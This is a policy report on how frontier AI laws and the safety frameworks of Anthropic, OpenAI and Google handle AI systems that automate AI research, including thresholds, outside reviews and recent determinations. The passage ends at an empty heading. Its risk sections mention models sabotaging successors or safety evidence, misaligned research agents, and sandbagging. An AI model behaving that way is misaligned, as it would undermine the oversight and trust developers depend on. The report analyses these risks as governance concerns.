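# How frontier AI laws treat AI systems that automate AI research

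## What is automated AI research, and why is it treated as a risk?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and training models, with little or no human labour. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, already use their own models for part of this work, and some want to automate all of it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's announced goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with people from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society.

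The European Union and three US states now have rules under which frontier developers write down how they will handle a set of severe dangers. Most of these are ways a model could harm people, such as by helping someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Automated research fits poorly with the others because a model does not harm anyone just by improving another model.

### The steps of AI research

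Work on a better model starts with an idea, such as a change to the training data or method. Researchers design an experiment to test it, write the code, run the experiment (often on a small model) and interpret the results. Ideas that test well go into a full training run, and staff then evaluate the finished model. Toner and colleagues split this work between two jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor the runs and build datasets. Toner and colleagues also rank the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, from software and hardware engineering (easiest) through conducting experiments and then ideation to strategy and leadership (hardest).

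AI systems have moved well up the lower half. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. It also reports that Claude can match or outdo skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified well. AI's contribution to training and evaluation is less visible from outside. Models filter training data and grade other models' answers on a massive scale, and one company employee told the CSET workshop that he was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

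Humans still mostly choose the ideas. To test how far this is changing, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off on a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the human's choice left room for improvement. On another 127 moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that newer models are getting better at choosing next steps, but weak evidence that models can replace a good researcher's judgement. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI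 Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, concludes that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding is limited to disclosed systems because outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish.

### Four notions that people often merge

Discussions of automated AI research often conflate automating research tasks, accelerating AI progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Each can occur without the next, so a rule aimed at one may not cover the others.

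Automation concerns the share of research tasks that AI performs, while acceleration is the factor by which AI assistance raises the pace of AI progress. Toner and colleagues blur the two by defining AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. But AI can automate a large share of the work while speeding up research only modestly. Suppose that coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even instantaneous coding would only double the project's speed, because the other half of the work would still take as long as it did. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered the same limit as Claude produced more code and human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

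No one yet knows how large the acceleration might become, though some have made explicit guesses. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, starts from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that human-led research makes a developer's use of computing power about four times as efficient each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, having ten times as many, most of them software, would make the yearly gain fortyfold. Ball thinks this is unlikely. Human researchers may already be finding most of the worthwhile gains, in which case automation might only double the yearly figure, or add a fifth to it.

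Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. The term has no settled meaning, as sixty years of quotations in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) show. Anthropic, in an essay co-written by Jack Clark, reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened yet. Clark calls this the "maximalist" version and distinguishes it from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI companies themselves begins to compound. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term more loosely, to cover everything from a model that revises its own output to one that conducts AI research. A statute that used the term without defining it would be hard to apply, because the loop has probably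 started in the prosaic sense but may be years off, or never come, in the maximalist sense.

An intelligence explosion is one possible result of the loop, in which each round of improvement makes the next one faster and machine abilities come to far exceed human ones. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in the 1960s. Whether a loop leads there depends on how much improvement each round yields. Participants in the CSET workshop repeatedly misunderstood one another on this question, which Toner and colleagues attribute to differing mental models of how automation proceeds. In the explosive model, AI starts by adding perhaps 20% to research productivity, takes over more of the work as it improves, and eventually multiplies output by ten, a hundred and a thousand. In the "fizzle" model, automation spreads just as widely, but research yields too little for a given input to keep the improvements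 compounding, and capabilities level off early. Others expect the tasks that AI can't do to limit overall progress, as in the coding example above, or expect progress to keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

Evidence may not settle this disagreement in advance. Someone who expects fast progress can take a rising share of automated tasks as a sign that the rest will be automated sooner. A sceptic can answer that the automated tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and grade, so quick progress on them only means that progress will stall sooner on the rest. Still, the workshop's participants broadly agreed that explosion scenarios are possible and justify preparing now.

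### Why a research skill counts as a danger

When a developer tests a model for skill with biological weapons or hacking, it is testing for skills that a malicious user could turn on a victim more or less directly. Skill at AI research poses an indirect risk. It produces a more capable model, and the danger lies in what that model can do and how soon it arrives. For example, a model that is poor at virology but excellent at machine learning could still speed the arrival of a later model that is good at virology.

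How far it would do so is disputed. Some of the CSET participants found it self-evident that systems able to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected that such systems would need costly data from each new field, or long rounds of physical trial and error, before they had much effect outside the companies that built them. If the second group is right, effects elsewhere would lag behind the automation of AI research, and governments could use that time to prepare.

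Four routes to harm recur in this literature:

1. Safeguards fall behind. Dangerous capabilities appear faster than researchers, executives and officials can notice them, understand them and respond.
2. Flaws or sabotage pass into successor models. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models (their pursuit of goals that nobody intended) could compound as models build their successors, and a misaligned research agent might also bend the process towards its own ends deliberately.
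3. Someone steals or misuses a research system. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents hold insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so whoever compromises one could subtly influence the AI systems that come after it.
4. Power concentrates in a few hands. The gap widens between the models that a leading company keeps for itself and those that everyone else can use, and the companies or countries with the most computing power pull further ahead.

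Only some of these risks depend on an intelligence explosion. Research agents already have the access that makes them worth attacking, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a current security problem. The risks that safeguards fall behind and that new systems inherit flaws grow as more research is automated, because people read less of the work and have less time to read it. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers towards automation even where developers dislike these effects.

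Automated AI research could also do good. Anthropic expects that systems able to do AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science, with large benefits for health care and other fields. Automation can also help with routine engineering. When Anthropic ran an automated reviewer on its past code changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

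Faster safety research is the benefit most relevant to regulation. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude-powered agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Many safety questions can't be scored this way, so safety research may not speed up as much as research that makes models more capable. Still, a blanket ban on companies automating research would also stop this kind of safety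 work.

### Frameworks and thresholds

The rules in force build on safety frameworks, which developers were writing before any law required them. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model has them. Twenty companies signed up to a light version of this approach in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A framework mandate is a law, or a code that companies use to show compliance with a law, that requires developers to write a safety framework and follow it.

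California's statute, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds", but the developer decides what those thresholds are.

A mandate specifies, at least in outline, the risk domains that developers must assess, meaning categories of harm or dangerous capability. The US state bills in the CSIS comparison all cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

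These texts use two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability that triggers further assessment or safeguards. A developer might, for example, promise tighter security once a model can give a novice real help towards building a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations, that lawmakers use to decide which models a law covers. A model can be far above the compute threshold but still below every capability threshold in its developer's framework.

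Lawmakers use compute because they can quantify it before anyone knows what a model can do, and because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, models have tended to become more powerful as developers trained them with more of it. But much AI research consists of finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so better automated research may lead to strong models below a fixed compute threshold sooner. California partly addresses this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

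### The instruments

The EU AI Act is binding law. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models fall on providers of models "with systemic risk". This class includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The European AI Office can also designate smaller models. According to CSIS, these providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act gives few details about these duties, so the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models supplies them. Developers who sign the Code's safety and security chapter commit to writing a framework with measurable risk tiers and to going ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

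Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show compliance with the Act by other appropriate means but can't opt out of the Act. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

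California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It defines a frontier model by a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's top tier of duties but none under SB 53. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 and around fifteen between the two thresholds, though the count leaves out any model that Epoch had not estimated. SB 53's framework duty applies only to large frontier developers, those that also have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue.

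New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will apply from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and the amendments bring it into line with California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Both laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) adds that a new state office will have the power to make rules under the act, whereas California's statute mostly leaves such rules to later legislation.

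Illinois is the third state with such a law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Those two states require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while CSIS reports that Illinois requires third-party evaluation and also places duties on the evaluators.

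## What thresholds have developers set, and have their models reached them?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set a threshold for AI research in their safety frameworks. Each company decides whether it has reached its own threshold, and can rewrite it. In November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on anything its current models had done. The threshold's wording allows this, and Anthropic has revised that wording four times since it introduced the threshold in October 2024.

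### Anthropic's threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for "automated R&D in key domains". It covers AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it finds this field easier to assess and thinks faster AI research could by itself very quickly lead to every other danger in the policy.

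Either replacement or acceleration meets the threshold. Replacement means that Anthropic's models could stand in for all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Acceleration means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling (as opposed to more staff or computing power), and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

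Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. This is a steep requirement because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate means roughly an 81-fold scaleup in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

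Progress has to double against two baselines, the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate that it has actually seen without them, over at least three model generations. Suppose that progress would by now have fallen to half its old pace, because good ideas were getting harder to find, but AI assistance has kept it at the old pace. AI would then be responsible for half of all progress, but Anthropic would still be below its threshold because progress would not have doubled against the past rate.

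Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold in July 2026, largely to settle how it applies when AI speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. It argues that if the two keep cancelling out, the existing trend may well just continue, and it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a reasonable account of what makes a feedback loop dangerous. But a company that relies on AI for half of its progress already has most of the oversight problems of automated research, whether or not its overall pace is rising.

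Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on what the company then develops or deploys. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the Trust only when its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

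Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work, with no automatic pause. The company plans to:

- carry out "moonshot" research projects on securing its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, including the AI systems themselves;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by looking at their internal workings;
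- become better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined;
- publish the results in Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

Anthropic had started or finished some of this well before it declared the threshold met. It reported in April 2026 that the moonshot projects were under way, and according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the jailbreak goal on 6 October 2026, at least for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

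Anthropic also lists what it thinks every frontier developer should do at this point, and these recommendations are far more demanding than its own plans. A developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). This includes teams backed by leading states and insiders with full access, even the chief executive. Developers should also be able to show that their models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Anthropic expects that preventing theft to this standard would require something like level 4 on RAND's five-level security scale. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone.

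Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a model past the threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the strong argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors have weak safeguards.

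### How the threshold and the pledge to pause changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. The company said it added this threshold because models skilled at AI research could produce advances faster than it could evaluate them, and because this skill might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

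In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. The upper level was a dramatic acceleration in effective scaling, which version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined as two years' progress in one year, measured at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that over that period training compute had grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms had contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training a factor of about 3, for a combined factor of 35 a year. Reaching the upper level would therefore take a one-year increase of 35 squared, or roughly a thousandfold.

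On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that level, Anthropic would have had to set out the most immediate risks from models pursuing goals of their own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

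Version 3.0 replaced the whole policy two weeks later. The policy no longer includes AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating entry-level research, which was not easy to measure. The threshold for AI research has risen to replacing all researchers or doubling the pace of progress. A separate threshold partly overlaps with AI R&D-4 and applies when companies rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly sabotage their successors or the evidence about their safety. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities, their tendencies and its own monitoring in its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 includes a note that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" that would trigger milder measures.

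Two further revisions dealt with the meaning of "doubling". Version 3.0 described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers pointed out could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of progress. In explaining the July revision, Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

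The February 2026 rewrite also ended the unconditional promise that had made the earlier thresholds matter. Anthropic had presented its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. Since version 3.0, the promise to delay has depended on the competitive situations described above. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some of what Anthropic now recommends to the industry used to be among its unilateral commitments. Other commitments remain unconditional, including the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

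Anthropic describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin, who lists the rewrite among the reasons to doubt what kind of company Anthropic is. He objects that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

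How much Anthropic gave up depends on whether it would have kept the old promise under pressure, which nobody can know. A weakness of the new promises, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. A commitment that takes effect only on "clear evidence" about rivals' unreleased models is easy to keep, because that evidence will rarely exist. Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but it does not commit to it.

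### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the revision dropped the distinction between low and medium risk to focus on two levels, High and Critical. The revision kept self-improvement among the risks OpenAI tracks.

Under this second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research. Either of two signs would be enough. The early sign is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The late sign is progress of a whole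 model generation, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Taking a fifth of the time is a fivefold speed-up, so a company could pass Anthropic's twofold threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's late sign. OpenAI's High level looks much closer. Models that write most of a company's code, as Anthropic says Claude does, already do a good part of a mid-career engineer's job, although the share of code they write doesn't measure how much they help a researcher.

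OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

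The safeguards for self-improvement are less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in cyber offence triggers both security controls and protections against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls. OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities in any category, and the framework's default is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards.

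On paper, this is the firmest consequence that any of the three companies attaches to automated AI research, but the 2025 revision also gave OpenAI more freedom to consider its rivals' conduct. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, might now release one with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model. Experts were divided over the revision, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

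*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the threshold because its wording is too loose and because OpenAI itself decides whether its models have reached it. Models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and OpenAI gives no criterion for when this adds up to a superhuman research scientist. The system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that comes with the model) lists outside evaluators for biology, cyber offence and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), but none for self-improvement. The second problem is more serious, because a vague definition matters less when someone with no stake in the answer applies it.

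### Google's two levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when Google has used it to speed up AI development and AI progress has accelerated substantially from historical rates as a result. It reaches "automation level 1" when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

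Google gives no figure for "substantially" and no period for "historical rates", so it has more discretion than Anthropic to decide when acceleration counts. Google's acceleration level also requires the speed-up to have already happened, whereas Anthropic can declare its threshold met in advance, as it did in November 2026.

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. For AI research, it may use its own experience as evidence, reasoning that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into the field than Google does. This is sensible because a company can see its own staff working faster long before a standard test shows it, but it also means that much of the best evidence stays inside the company.

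Google recommends security at level 3 of the RAND scale for a model at the acceleration level and level 4 for one at the automation level, because it judges that a thief would gain more from the latter. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its workflows, so stolen weights would be less useful on their own. A model that could replace whole research teams might let anyone with enough computing power reach far greater capabilities in a short time.

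Google can make exceptions to these recommendations. For example, it can accept weaker security measures if they match what other companies apply to similar models, and it says that level 4 only makes sense if the whole field adopts it. Before releasing a model at either level, or putting it to high-risk use internally, Google requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. For further development, only the security condition applies. If Google concludes that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities.

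At Google, an "appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the framework, welcomes the higher security standards but calls the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

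The three definitions compare as follows.

| Developer | Replacing or assisting researchers | Speeding up progress | Self-improvement without humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of 5 | Twice the baseline rate, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation | No separate test |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, against a 2024 baseline | Critical, late sign: a model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Critical: fully automated AI research; the early sign is a superhuman research scientist |
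| Google, April 2026 | Replaces any team working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates, with no set factor | No separate test |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Other developers are less consistent about setting a threshold for AI research. Amazon's 2025 framework has a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's 2025 framework includes AI research under "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyber offence and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control but had no threshold for AI research.

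### Anthropic's determination of November 2026

Anthropic's assessments of whether its models had reached its thresholds changed from "no" to "yes" within a year, and METR questioned several of them. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report's argument did not adequately support this conclusion, which does not mean the conclusion was wrong.

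In its next Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

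A factor of 1.97 is extremely close to the threshold of a doubling. On Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold progress a year, it means about 76-fold progress a year, against 81-fold for a full doubling, and it is doubtful that anyone can measure AI progress that finely. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

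On 5 November METR published a broader assessment, based on interviews with staff and about eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

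This resembles Anthropic's definition of a doubling, but Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest it reached without much help from AI, over at least three model generations, rather than with the pace a year earlier. METR also had caveats, which Chan and Huamani set out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speed-up might apply only to tasks that are easy to grade, or Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, making the recent figure look larger. METR's best guess was that AI assistance caused the speed-up, and it was confident that growth in training compute did not.

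Meanwhile Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its view of the threshold changed over successive drafts of its prospectus. Zinner traces the changes:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
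- On 10 November it announced that it had determined the threshold to be met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, however, Anthropic says it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and does not think it is close to replacing the company's researchers. Zinner points out that this can be true alongside the earlier statement, which is about the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

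A good argument for allowing a determination based on expectation is that benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, and its redactions kept METR from communicating forecasts for future models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands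 against its policy.

The 10 November filing also set the price range for Anthropic's share sale, which would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks generously in a prospectus, so Anthropic may have been readier to declare the threshold met there than elsewhere. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

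Because Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed based on what it expects, some of the policy's consequences are also uncertain. Anthropic must obtain an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If Mythos 5.2 doesn't cross it, this duty may not yet apply, even though Anthropic says that the company as a whole has met the threshold. The promise to delay when Anthropic is in the lead extends to models it will develop "imminently", so it could apply already, but only with clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

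Anthropic slowed down within weeks of declaring the threshold met, although its policy did not require it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on safeguards, and said that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. Amodei said that this was not a response to a safety incident.

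In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, after rating earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) identifies the model as Astra and says that this finding, a security incident involving the company Hugging Face, and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI made the announcement without waiting for proof that the model had these capabilities. If it applied the same standard to self-improvement, it would probably have to act well before its records showed a fivefold speed-up.

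### Can developers move a threshold as they approach it?

A developer that sets its own threshold can change it when a model gets close, and critics worry that commercial pressure will lead developers to do so. Anthropic's record gives them some reason to worry. In early February 2026, Anthropic said it could barely rule out AI R&D-4, and by the end of the month it had a new policy without that level. The July revision took effect one week before the date by which METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold.

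The July change probably made little difference, because it excludes cases in which the overall pace is steady or falling, and METR found that Anthropic's pace was rising. The February change matters more, because it removed a threshold that the next few models might well have crossed. In exchange, Anthropic committed to regular Risk Reports that discuss sabotage by its models whether or not they have crossed any threshold for AI research. These reports arguably give the public more information, but they don't replace a condition that Anthropic had to satisfy before going ahead.

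Developers reply that their early thresholds were guesses about systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic gave up its predefined tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or raise false alarms, and it now considers detailed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and says it expects the framework to change substantially. The framework also lets Google move an alert threshold if a model sets off the alert but Google judges it to be still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original test was too easy, as AI benchmarks have often been, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Google moved a threshold for that reason or because it was convenient.

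Developers can also change which dangers they track when they revise their frameworks. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because, it said, persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this reason entirely unconvincing. A developer could drop self-improvement in the same way unless a law required it to keep the category.

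Anthropic declared its threshold met on the basis of a forecast, when it could have pointed to its current models and waited. This is the best evidence against the simple suspicion that developers will avoid finding that they have reached their thresholds. But by then Anthropic had made the consequences of crossing the threshold much milder. Under its old policy, it was supposed to stop if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards, which gave it a strong reason to find that it hadn't. The current policy mostly calls for security work, monitoring and reports, so it is easier for Anthropic to answer honestly, but the answer also matters less. The policy may soon change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

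## Can the speed-up of AI research be measured well enough for a legal threshold?

Anthropic declared its own threshold met based on a forecast, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. A regulator that attached duties to the same threshold would have to show that a particular company had crossed it, possibly in court and over that company's objections. The regulator would have little evidence to use. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by frontier developers on how much of their research AI performs, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much AI's ideas have improved their models. Developers do publish some figures, but most describe how much of the work AI does or how capable it is, whereas a law about acceleration requires a measure of how much faster the research is going.

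### Shares of code and of research work

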